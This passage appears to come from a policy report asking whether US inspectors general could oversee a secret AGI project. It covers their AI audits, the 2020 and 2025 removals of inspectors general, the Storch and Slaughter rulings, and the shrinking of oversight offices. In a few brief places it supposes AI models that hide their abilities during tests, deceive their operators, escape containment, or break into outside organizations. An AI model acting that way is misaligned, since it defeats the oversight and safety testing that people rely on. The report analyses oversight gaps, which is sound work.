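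For a secret AGI project, this audit's limits matter more than its findings. The auditors covered only AI that the Energy Department paid for and used in its own intelligence activities. They excluded AI that the national laboratories develop with money from other intelligence agencies. If the CIA paid a laboratory to build a model and managers skipped the containment tests, an audit with this scope would miss the skipped tests.

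A year later, in December 2025, the IG reported that the Energy Department still lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI, according to MeriTalk. President Trump had launched the Genesis Mission a month earlier, giving the department a much larger role in AI.

### Reviews the public can't read

The NSA has had at least two IG reviews of its AI, but the public summaries contain very little information. The defense news service Inside Defense reported that the DoD IG announced the first in August 2020, terminated it in July 2021 and restarted it the next month jointly with the NSA's IG. The two offices planned to assess how the NSA used AI in its signals intelligence operations and whether it followed the relevant guidance, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021).

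The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed AI in actual intelligence work. It might have been one of the most useful reviews for judging how IGs would handle a secret project, but it is classified. Its public web page links to a copy in the office's collection of released records but doesn't summarize any findings.

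The NSA's IG later completed the audit that Congress had ordered. The IG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarizes the result in one sentence, which says that the agency's governance of AI was "still evolving" and that its oversight could be stronger. The NSA agreed with the recommendations, and the IG reported no interference. But a reader can't tell from this summary whether the auditors found a missing policy document or a model that analysts should have stopped using.

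Congress knows more than the public, because the law required each IG to brief the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. The law also required audits from IGs who publish little, such as the CIA's. The public therefore can't tell from the lack of a published report whether an IG has examined a secret AI system.

### What the published findings leave out

The published findings are strongest on whether agencies have the right documents and procedures. They offer much less evidence about the AI systems themselves.

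| Kind of finding | Published example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The Defense Department lacked an accurate way to track its AI projects in 2020 | Whether a list would include compartmented projects |
| Contract management | Officials monitored Project Maven's contracts properly but did not document their methods | Whether the contractors' software worked reliably |
| Data security | Four parts of the Defense Department and two contractors applied security controls inconsistently | Whether an outsider could have stolen a model |
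| Legal and policy compliance | The FBI and DEA missed a deadline for reporting to Congress | Whether staff followed the rules for a particular model |
| Model behavior | None in the findings described above | Whether a model stays within its limits, deceives its operators or can escape |

The lack of findings on model behavior partly reflects when the IGs did this work. In 2020, an AI system that sorted images was unlikely to break out of its computers, and weak data security was a more realistic danger. By 2026, AI agents had broken into outside organizations during tests, so an audit that covered only policies and contracts would miss that risk.

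IGs have asked about a technology's safety while it was still being developed. In the early 2000s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing Terrorism Information Awareness, a program to search large collections of data for signs of terrorist plots. After three senators raised concerns, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined whether the developers had included safeguards to ensure that officials would manage and control the technology properly. An IG could ask the same question about an AI model without waiting for it to cause harm.

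### Technical staff

An IG would need people who could recognize a weak safety test. The IC IG recognized this need by 2019, when it chose AI as a subject for review and turned to government experts, universities and companies to learn how intelligence agencies used AI and to improve its own audits, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). It also began exploring a group where IG offices could work together on AI.

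Other offices have some technical staff of their own. Specialists helped with the Trailblazer audit, and the Energy Department's IG gave its AI audit to a unit for cyber assessments and data analysis. But a specialist who can find a security flaw in a network may not know how to tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities during a test.

Hiring people with that knowledge would be difficult. The Justice Department's chief AI officer told the IG's auditors that recruiting and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest obstacle to using AI, because private companies paid much more. FBI officials added that many people with the right skills could not pass a background investigation. An IG's office would probably have the same problems, and its recruits would also need access to each compartment they audited.

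IGs can bring in outsiders for work that their own staff can't do. The NSA's IG, for example, hired an accounting firm to audit the agency's 2024 financial statements, but the firm could not give an opinion because the NSA lacked enough evidence for some important account balances. Outside AI experts could have a similar problem if a secret project had kept poor records of its tests, but they could at least report that the evidence was missing.

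## Could the president lawfully remove inspectors general in 2020 and 2025?

An inspector general (IG) who finds a serious problem in a secret program may lose the job before finishing the report. The president can remove a Senate-confirmed IG for almost any reason, but a statute requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation first. In 2020, President Trump gave notice with very little explanation. In January 2025, he dismissed about 17 IGs without notice, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law. She did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made the answer harder to predict.

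### How the notice rule developed

The dispute over removal dates to the drafting of the Inspector General Act. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey 2021) describes an early House bill that would have required the president to tell both chambers why he had removed an inspector general. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Attorney General* objected in 1977 that this was "an improper restriction on the President's exclusive power" to remove officers he had appointed. A House committee disagreed, but the House replaced the requirement with a proposal that the head of GAO investigate each removal. The Senate restored the requirement, and it became law in 1978.

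The 1978 rule let the president explain a removal after it had happened. In 2008, Congress required him to send his reasons at least 30 days beforehand, so that members could try to talk him out of a removal they thought was political. A separate statute sets a similar rule for the IC IG, with the notice going to the intelligence committees.

None of these laws requires the president to have cause, meaning a legally recognized ground such as neglect of duty or misconduct, to remove an IG. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act wrote in its report that it expected "some justification" other than a wish to get rid of an IG whose work embarrassed the executive branch, but the statute does not include that expectation. The House voted for a cause requirement before the 2008 law was passed, but Congress again left it out. IGs disagreed about whether to require cause. According to GAO, some people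 feared that an IG who was hard to remove would become isolated from the agency and lose the working relationship that the job depends on.

The Postal Service's IG is an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2023) notes that the postal governors can remove that IG only for cause, and only if seven of the nine agree.

An early case showed that the notice rule required little of the president. In 2009, President Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the IG of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. Obama told Congress only that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, and put him on administrative leave for the 30-day notice period. Walpin sued to get his job back, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2011, as Garvey recounts. The court held that Obama's explanation met the "minimal statutory mandate" and that the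 Act delayed an IG's removal without giving the IG a right to keep working in the meantime.

### The removals of 2020

Garvey counts two permanent and two acting IGs whom Trump removed or replaced within two months in 2020.

| Inspector general | When | What Trump did | Reason given to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson, IC IG | April 3 | Gave notice of removal and put him on leave | Lack of confidence |
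| Glenn Fine, acting DoD IG | Early April | Named another acting IG | None required |
| Steve Linick, State Department IG | May 15 | Gave notice of removal and put him on leave | Lack of confidence |
| Mitch Behm, acting Transportation Department IG | Mid-May | Named another acting IG | None required |

Atkinson had told Congress about the 2019 complaint over Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Trump's letter did not mention the complaint, but he told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done a terrible job with it. The removal was close to the kind the Senate committee had hoped to discourage in 1978. It was probably still lawful, because Trump had sent a letter about as detailed as Obama's.

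Fine had been acting DoD IG since 2016, without Senate confirmation to the post. Other IGs had just chosen him to lead the new committee overseeing pandemic spending, and he lost that role too when Trump replaced him as acting IG. The notice rule protects only permanent IGs, so Trump could replace him without notice. The same gap would matter in a secret AI project if the office overseeing it had only an acting head.

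Trump's choice of replacements caused a separate worry because, at the State and Transportation Departments, he gave the job to political appointees who already worked there. The new acting IG at Transportation also continued to run one of the department's agencies, so the programs he was responsible for auditing included his own.

Several congressional committees opened investigations. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley asked Trump to explain more fully why he removed Atkinson. On May 15, the day of the letter about Linick, the House passed the HEROES Act, a pandemic relief bill that would have allowed inspectors general to be removed only for listed reasons such as inefficiency, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. The bill did not become law.

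Garvey concluded that Trump and Obama may both have complied with the Act, but that placing inspectors general on leave and citing only lost confidence did not fit what Congress had hoped the rule would achieve.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress responded in December 2022 with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, which addressed each of these weaknesses without requiring cause:

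- **Reasons:** The president must now send Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons." A letter like Obama's or Trump's would probably no longer be enough.
- **Leave:** The president generally can't put an IG on leave during the 30 days before a removal. He may do so if he decides that the IG's presence is a threat, for example to other people or to evidence, and he must explain that to Congress.
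- **Replacements:** When the post falls vacant, the IG's deputy normally takes over. The president may choose someone else, but that person must come from an IG's office.

Under this law, the president can still remove an IG for a bad reason if he sends Congress a letter explaining the reason in detail and then waits a month. The requirement is meant to deter removals a president would be embarrassed to explain in writing, and to give Congress time to respond to the others. Both safeguards depend on the president sending the letter.

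### January 24, 2025

On the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 IGs, including Robert Storch, the DoD IG and a former NSA IG. The White House personnel office notified them in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers, networks and buildings. Christi Grimm, who had led more than 1,600 auditors, investigators and other staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, learned of her dismissal from one of these emails, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

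Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice or case-specific reasons. The White House later called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system," according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*. The White House thus gave a reason, but it was the same accusation against all of them, with no evidence about any particular IG.

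Eight of the dismissed IGs sued on February 12. In the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, they asked the court to declare that they were still the lawful IGs of their agencies, to stop those agencies from obstructing them, and to order back pay. They based their case on the missing notice and reasons, and did not claim that Trump needed cause to remove them.

### Why the judge did not reinstate them

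The case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, went to Judge Ana Reyes in Washington. Two days after suing, the IGs asked for an emergency order, which Reyes refused in a ten-minute hearing. She criticized their lawyers for making the request three weeks after the dismissals and threatened them with sanctions if they did not withdraw the request.

The government argued that the president did not have to wait 30 days after telling Congress before removing an inspector general, as Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025) reported, and that such a limit would violate the Constitution. Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), arguing that the Constitution lets the president remove officials at will unless a narrow exception applies. Twenty-nine Democratic senators filed a brief calling for the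 inspectors general to be reinstated.

At a hearing on March 27, Reyes doubted that reinstatement would achieve much, but she also said that she was uncomfortable with letting Trump break the law without consequence. She ruled on September 24, 2025, eight months after the dismissals. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The Act requires notice and a detailed rationale. Trump gave neither, so it was "obvious" that he had violated it.
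2. A court can order an official's reinstatement only if the official would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't make good later.
3. If Reyes reinstated the IGs, Trump could send Congress a proper notice the same day and remove them lawfully a month later.
4. The IGs had therefore lost at most 30 days in office. Even if the Act is constitutional, Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as writing, their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm."

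Reyes wrote that the IGs "deserved better from their government" and praised their records one by one. She postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about another official Trump had fired.

The third step is hard to dispute, because the Act lets the president remove an IG 30 days after notifying Congress. But the court considered only what the IGs lost. Congress, which was not a party to the case, wrote the notice rule mainly to give its own members time to ask questions and object. An IG might also have used the month to finish a report or warn a committee, and paying the IG's salary for that month doesn't make up for the lost opportunity.

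The ruling leaves the law with a weak penalty. A president who ignores the notice rule can still remove an IG, and can do so a month sooner than one who follows it. The main cost to the government may be damages. If the court measures the loss as it did in September 2025, each IG might receive only about a month's pay, although the IGs asked for more.

The case resumed after the Supreme Court's decision. The two sides filed a joint report on July 13, 2026, and on July 20 Reyes told them to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which let a judge decide a case without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on July 22, lists a conference for the week of August 24 and no ruling on back pay.

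### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. By statute, the president could remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025, Trump fired her and another commissioner without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, much as he had told the IGs.

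In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld this protection for FTC members in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The lower courts followed that precedent and ruled for Slaughter. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and must be able to remove them to be responsible for what they do, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if he controls his subordinates. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision that let the president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He concluded that the FTC exercises executive power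 because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

Even after the ruling, the president cannot fire everyone in government. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and it declined to define the outer limits of executive power.

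The biggest gap concerns inferior officers, who have significant authority but are supervised by a principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary. Principal officers answer only to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court did not say whether Congress can still limit the removal of inferior officers or impose procedures for it.

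Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the decision is better read as applying only to principal officers. The 1935 precedent was about principal officers, and the majority did not cite the separate decisions that let Congress protect other officials from removal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also described the holding as one about principal officers. But Roberts wrote mostly about "subordinates," a word that could cover almost anyone in the executive branch. Bednar expects the administration to use that ambiguity.

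A trial judge has since taken the narrower view. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump dislikes, was fired in July 2025 by an email that gave no reason. Prosecutors in her position can be removed only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. Judge Furman's ruling of October 26, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), upheld those limits as constitutional and found that *Slaughter* did not apply to inferior officers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reported that he ordered her reinstatement on paper, with back pay up to December 20, 2025, when she had accepted another job. The Justice Department said it would appeal.

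### Could Congress require cause for removing an IG?

Before *Slaughter*, Congress could probably have required the president to have cause to remove an inspector general. Garvey concluded in 2021 that such a requirement would be constitutional for most IGs, because they investigate and report but can't run programs or order an agency to do anything. He warned that the Court's decisions were changing and that his conclusion was uncertain.

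*Slaughter* weakens that conclusion but doesn't settle the question. Its rule is that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him," so one question is whether an IG exercises that power. The Court relied on the FTC's powers to write rules for the public, decide cases and sue companies in its own name, and an IG does none of these things. But IGs do subpoena contractors, and investigators at many IG offices can make arrests and carry out search warrants. A court could easily call that executive power. If Congress then gave the IC IG's office the law-enforcement authority that Christopher Fox wants for it, that might also strengthen the president's claim to control the office.

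IGs could also argue that they are inferior officers because the agency head supervises them. In the Defense Department, the Secretary has direct control over audits that need secret information and can stop them. That power would help the IG's legal case, since closer supervision makes an officer look more clearly inferior.

But being an inferior officer may not be enough to protect an IG from removal. The old decisions that Bednar discusses allow Congress to protect inferior officers whom a department head appoints, while the president appoints the DoD IG, the IC IG and the CIA IG. Their position is closer to that of the postmaster in *Myers*, an inferior officer whom the president had appointed and was allowed to fire. The IGs of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom their directors choose, might have a better claim to protection.

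A law that required cause for removing the IGs most likely to oversee a secret AI project would therefore be vulnerable to a legal challenge, though a court might uphold it.

### Is the notice rule constitutional?

The notice rule restricts a president much less than a cause requirement would, because he can still remove any IG for any reason without anyone's permission.

The case against the 30-day rule is that it still makes the president wait to remove an IG. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work," and the rule does roughly that for 30 days. He also quoted James Madison's view that Congress has no right to "diminish or modify" the president's executive power, and a month's delay does modify it, if only slightly. The delay could also matter in practice, because an IG whom the president no longer trusted would normally keep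 access to secret programs for another month, although the president could put the IG on leave if he judged the IG to be a threat.

Slaughter's lawyers had argued that Congress could reasonably let the president remove some officers only for certain causes "and through certain processes." The Court rejected the argument. The government could say that the notice rule is such a process, but this probably reads too much into the passage. The Court was explaining why judges shouldn't uphold removal limits merely because they seem reasonable. The law before it required cause, so the Court didn't need to decide whether a law requiring only written notice and a waiting period would be valid.

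Supporters of the rule can point out that Congress creates these offices, decides what they do and controls their money, so it has good reason to want to know why one of its main sources of information is leaving. The law in *Myers* gave the Senate a veto over a removal, whereas the notice rule gives Congress only information and time. In 2020, the Court discussed a statute that requires the president to tell the Senate his reasons for removing the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. It suggested that the president could still remove that official for any reason. The Court seems to have treated a duty to explain as compatible with removal at will, though it did not rule on whether the duty was valid.

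The Senate committee's original defense of the rule is now of limited use to its supporters. In 1978, the committee argued that a report to Congress "after the fact of removal" did not impair the president's power. That argument has not applied since 2008, when Congress began requiring the report 30 days before the removal. The committee also argued that the rule would be justified even if it constrained the president somewhat, but *Slaughter* makes that argument harder to win.

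A court could therefore strike down the 30-day wait but still require the president to send Congress a detailed explanation. An explanation sent on the day of the removal could still prompt hearings, but members would have lost their chance to change the president's mind. The *Comey* ruling helps the IGs somewhat because it upheld a duty to give notice as well as a requirement of cause for removal. However, it concerned an officer whom the Attorney General appoints, and it does not bind Judge Reyes.

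### If the president removed an IG during an AI audit

Suppose the DoD IG is examining skipped containment tests in a Defense special access program, and the president decides on March 15, 2027, to remove the IG. If he follows the law, he sends both chambers of Congress his detailed reasons that day, and the removal takes effect on April 14. The IG normally stays at work until then and can finish interviews, secure copies of the test records and send a seven-day letter. To put the IG on leave before April 14, the president would have to explain what threat the IG posed.

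Secrecy would make the explanation less useful. If the true reason concerned a waived program, the president could put it in a classified letter that most members of Congress would not be allowed to read. The public might learn only that he had lost confidence in the IG.

If the president did what Trump did in 2025, the IG would receive an email on March 15 and lose access to the test records that day. The IG could sue and might win a ruling that the removal was unlawful. If the ruling took as long as it did in *Storch*, it would come in November, and the IG would still be out of office. The audit would pass to an acting IG, who by law would have to come from an IG's office. The acting IG could continue the work, but the president could replace them too, without giving Congress 30 days' notice.

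## What changed in the inspector general offices after the 2025 removals?

The inspector general (IG) offices kept working after President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs in January 2025, but with fewer staff. Several of their new heads had recently worked for the officials they now oversee. IGs in Cabinet departments published fewer audits and investigations, although some still issued reports that contradicted the administration. Most of the evidence comes from civilian departments, because the offices most likely to oversee a classified AI project publish much less about their work.

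### Who took over the national security offices

Robert Storch's dismissal left the DoD IG's office under an acting head. By August 2025, Trump had nominated Platte Moring to replace him, Peter Thomson as CIA IG and Christopher Fox as IC IG, according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025). Tamara Johnson was acting IC IG that summer, and the Senate confirmed Fox in October.

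According to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for Public Citizen, Fox had been a senior adviser to the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, and had run the part of her office that handles declassification and documents for Congress. He thus started the job overseeing his former boss. Pasternak found only one earlier appointment with that kind of conflict, in 1981. The conflict ended when Gabbard resigned, which Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* dates to June 2026.

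In handling the 2025 complaint about Gabbard, he told Congress about his office's repeated requests for guidance, which doesn't entirely fit the idea that he was there to protect her.

Moring was in office by the fall of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* quotes him calling oversight "a mission enabler" and lists his office's main concerns. They include fraud, the defense industry's capacity and deterring China, but none is specifically about AI.

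The NSA's and the Energy Department's IGs both continued to review AI in 2025.

### An adviser who reported to the DNI

On May 30, 2025, CIGIE told the House Oversight Committee that Gabbard's office had created "significant independence issues" by appointing a senior adviser to the IC IG. The adviser, Dennis Kirk, reportedly sat in the IG's offices and attended the IG's meetings but answered to Gabbard.

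According to House Oversight Committee Democrats, Gabbard's office put the IC IG's acting general counsel on leave that same month, while the counsel was trying to resolve these issues, and wanted Kirk to take over her duties. By law, the IC IG chooses the office's staff and appoints its lawyer, who reports to the IG.

The account comes from Gabbard's political opponents, but they attribute it to an email and a briefing from CIGIE, which makes it more credible. The IC IG's office received the completed complaint about Gabbard on May 21, so it was assessing a complaint about the DNI around the time someone who reported to her was attending its meetings. There is no public evidence that Kirk saw the complaint or influenced how the office handled it. But an engineer who knew about the arrangement would have good reason to hesitate before reporting skipped safety tests in a DNI project.

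In August 2026, news reports said the administration had moved Kirk to the Interior Department IG's office. Broadwater (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that Kirk would take over the office. Common Dreams' *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'* reported that the office still had a different acting head. The office declined to comment.

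### Hegseth's changes to complaints

In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to how inspectors general in his department process whistleblower reports, including closer scrutiny of people who make several complaints, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups warned the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers.

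There is a reasonable case for filtering out baseless repeat complaints, which take up investigators' time and leave the accused waiting for an answer. But repeated complaints can also mean that a problem keeps happening. An engineer who reported one skipped containment test in March and another in June would count as a repeat complainant, even though the second report would make the first more worrying.

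### Fewer staff and fewer reports

The best figures on output come from *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. It compared the number of reports that Cabinet departments' IGs listed for October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average department's IG issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

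The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the largest drops in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in IG staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

This pattern suggests that staff losses caused much of the decline. The law requires IGs to do some audits, but they can usually choose whether to open an investigation, so investigations are easier to cut.

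The figures have limits. A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of the six months, so an office that sent its staff home would probably have finished fewer reports anyway. The Partnership for Public Service also counted a short report on one facility the same as a report on a whole department. Its analysis leaves out the IGs for the intelligence community, the CIA and the NSA.

The DoD IG's office shrank from 1,874 people in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026, a loss of about 14%, according to Pasternak. These totals don't show who left. If the few people who understood AI were among them, the office's still-large staff wouldn't help much.

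The White House's proposed 2027 budget would make further cuts, removing 85 full-time positions from the Homeland Security IG's office and $8.1 million of contracted support for work such as cybersecurity testing, digital forensics and data analysis, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. An IG would need similar skills to audit an AI system. Congress may not agree to the cuts, since the Partnership found that Congress had, on average, declined to reduce IG funding since fiscal year 2024.

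### The dispute over CIGIE's money

CIGIE trains IG staff, arranges reviews of their work and runs websites for many of the offices. In September 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, decided to give CIGIE no money for the fiscal year starting October 1, although funds were available. CIGIE's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told Congress that its closure would deprive IGs of services they had built up over 17 years, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*.

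CIGIE furloughed 25 employees and temporarily stopped operating. Its public library of IG reports went offline, along with more than two dozen IG websites that gave whistleblowers information or let them file complaints. An OMB spokesperson said IGs had become "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that OMB offered no evidence for this. Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, objected to OMB's decision to withhold the money, and OMB later released some of it.

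The dispute matters for secret programs because CIGIE told Congress about the adviser in the IC IG's office. Without CIGIE, the acting IC IG would have had to raise the issue alone while working under the DNI who had appointed him.

Cheryl Mason, whom Trump appointed as IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), now leads CIGIE. Its members elected her, according to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. A House bill, H.R. 9725, would abolish CIGIE and move some of its work to OMB, which had withheld CIGIE's money. A group of nonprofits opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), dated July 21.

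### GAO's findings on complaints against IGs

Republicans who want to change CIGIE have a stronger argument than OMB's in the record of its Integrity Committee, which investigates allegations against IGs and their senior staff. An employee who thinks an IG has buried a complaint could turn to this committee. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026) reported that the committee had received 16,245 complaints over four and a half years, which led to 460 cases for review and 15 completed investigation reports.

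Many of the complaints may have been weak or outside the committee's authority, so low numbers alone don't prove that it ignored good ones. But GAO also found that the committee reviewed many cases late and failed to document required information. According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), it dismissed some complaints as "frivolous" without a legal review. When its final reports differed from the investigators' conclusions, it didn't explain why in detail, according to a summary by Legis1, a website that follows Congress.

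The period GAO studied ended in March 2025, so the removals that January can't explain most of these failures. House Republicans had requested the review in September 2024. In a July 1, 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it was considering whether to remove or change CIGIE's duty to investigate IG offices. GAO instead recommended eight improvements to the work of CIGIE's Integrity Committee.

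### Pressure inside the civilian offices

*From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, a NOTUS news investigation published on August 21, 2026, describes what some of the new IGs did in office. It relies heavily on anonymous employees, some of whom clearly dislike their new bosses, but several of its claims have better support.

The best-supported case is at the VA. Mason was a senior adviser to VA Secretary Doug Collins before she became the department's IG. NOTUS obtained drafts of a report with sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting VA services. Mason removed those sections before publication, telling employees that the subject was outside the report's scope. She also confirmed to NOTUS that she had ended public alerts about urgent problems. Collins's office had said the alerts were distracting senior staff. Her office no longer routinely briefs the veterans committees before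 it publishes a report.

Mason said the alerts were burdensome and had little impact. She said she passes Collins's concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions herself, and argued that oversight is "not about 'gotcha' with the department." An IG can legitimately cut a section that lacks evidence or doesn't belong in a report. But the changes she confirmed all mean that Congress and the public learn less, or learn it later.

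The Labor Department's new IG, former Republican congressman Anthony D'Esposito, fired his office's head of investigations almost immediately after taking over, according to two people who spoke to NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into then-Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, whom D'Esposito knew from Congress. Chavez-DeRemer has since left the job, and the office had not released a report on her by late August. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS, so his reason for the firing is unknown.

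The acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, Brian Harrison, told staff that Congress wanted IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary." IGs do help managers fix problems, but their duty to report to Congress would make little sense if that were their whole job.

A White House spokesperson said Trump was restoring "integrity and transparency" to the government and that his nominees were highly qualified. Some of the new inspectors general say they are concentrating on fraud, which has always been a central part of the job.

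### Reports that still criticized the government

IGs have published several reports since 2025 that the administration probably did not welcome. The best known concerns Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app. In March 2025, he shared plans for military strikes in Yemen in a group chat that mistakenly included a journalist. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the DoD IG's office to investigate, and an acting IG opened a review in April.

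The office published its findings in December 2025. It concluded that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive operational information from his personal phone, and that this could have endangered American forces. Hegseth declined an interview but sent a written statement. He said the report cleared him.

The review shows that the office could still criticize the official who supervised it. But the press had already published the messages, and senators from both parties had publicly asked for the review, so the public would have noticed if the office had dropped it. If a secret AI project skipped tests, the public might not know about it or notice if the office dropped a review.

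Other reports suggest that this was not a one-off:

- **Tax enforcement:** In August 2026, the Treasury's tax IG reported that revenue from tax audits had fallen 35% in a year as the Internal Revenue Service lost thousands of enforcement staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.
- **Munitions:** In September, the DoD IG reported that the war with Iran had exposed serious weapons shortfalls, which Trump and Hegseth had publicly disputed. Yeni Şafak's *Pentagon watchdog says Iran war exposed US munitions shortfalls* adds that the White House had already asked Congress for $21 billion to buy munitions, so the finding also supported its budget request.
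- **Prosecutions:** In November, the Justice Department's IG named the fairness and integrity of the department's investigations and prosecutions as one of its top challenges, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*.

On November 20, 2026, the DoD IG also opened an audit that could cover AI companies. Auditors will examine whether officials prevented improper influence when awarding contracts, loans and investments, and will seek examples from several industries, including "super intelligence," according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). Democrats had requested the audit after the Washington Post reported on awards to companies with ties to Trump's sons. The audit might show whether the department chose an AI supplier fairly, but its stated purpose doesn't include checking whether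 the supplier's models are safe.

### What this evidence can show about independence

The figures show that IGs in Cabinet departments have been doing less work, but the figures can't measure how independent that work is. An office could publish as many reports as before while avoiding every subject that might anger the president. Broadwater reported that some of Trump's appointees had shifted their attention from the federal agencies they are meant to oversee to alleged fraud in the states, a change that wouldn't appear in a count of reports.

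An IG's appointment history is also an imperfect guide to how the IG will act. In 2024, a panel of other IGs found that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, had abused his authority, and it raised the possibility of removing him. Trump kept him. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities presents this as evidence that Trump did not fire the other IGs for misconduct. But Cuffari later accused the department of systematic obstruction, so an IG whom the president kept may still challenge the department.

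The hardest change to measure is the number of audits that offices never start. Employees at several offices told NOTUS that they were afraid to raise problems, and Paul Martin, whom Trump fired as IG of the U.S. Agency for International Development, said many offices were censoring themselves. But a spokesperson for the Justice Department's IG said in Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* that the office does not avoid "difficult or controversial" reviews.

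A GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had decided against opening a couple of reviews in 2025 because they seemed unlikely to achieve anything. Such direct accounts of abandoned work are rare. GAO works for Congress, so its staff have more protection from the president than an IG's staff do.

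## Can audits keep up with decisions about fast-moving AI?

An audit usually examines decisions that officials made months or years earlier. By the time an inspector general (IG) reports on an AI model, the project may have replaced it several times, and some of the harm may be permanent. This delay is a strong argument against relying on audits for a few kinds of decision, such as releasing a model, but a much weaker one for most of what IGs normally examine.

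### How long IG reviews take

Some of the most detailed figures on how long audits take come from the Homeland Security IG's office. GAO found that the office finished 79 of 102 audits within a year in fiscal year 2017, but only 7 of 67 in fiscal year 2020, when 35 took more than 18 months. The office had not tried to find out why its work was taking longer. According to Federal News Network, Chris Currie of GAO told Congress that the reports were sometimes out of date by the time they came out, which made them less useful. In January 2026, GAO reported that the office was still missing its timeliness goals for work on the Coast Guard.

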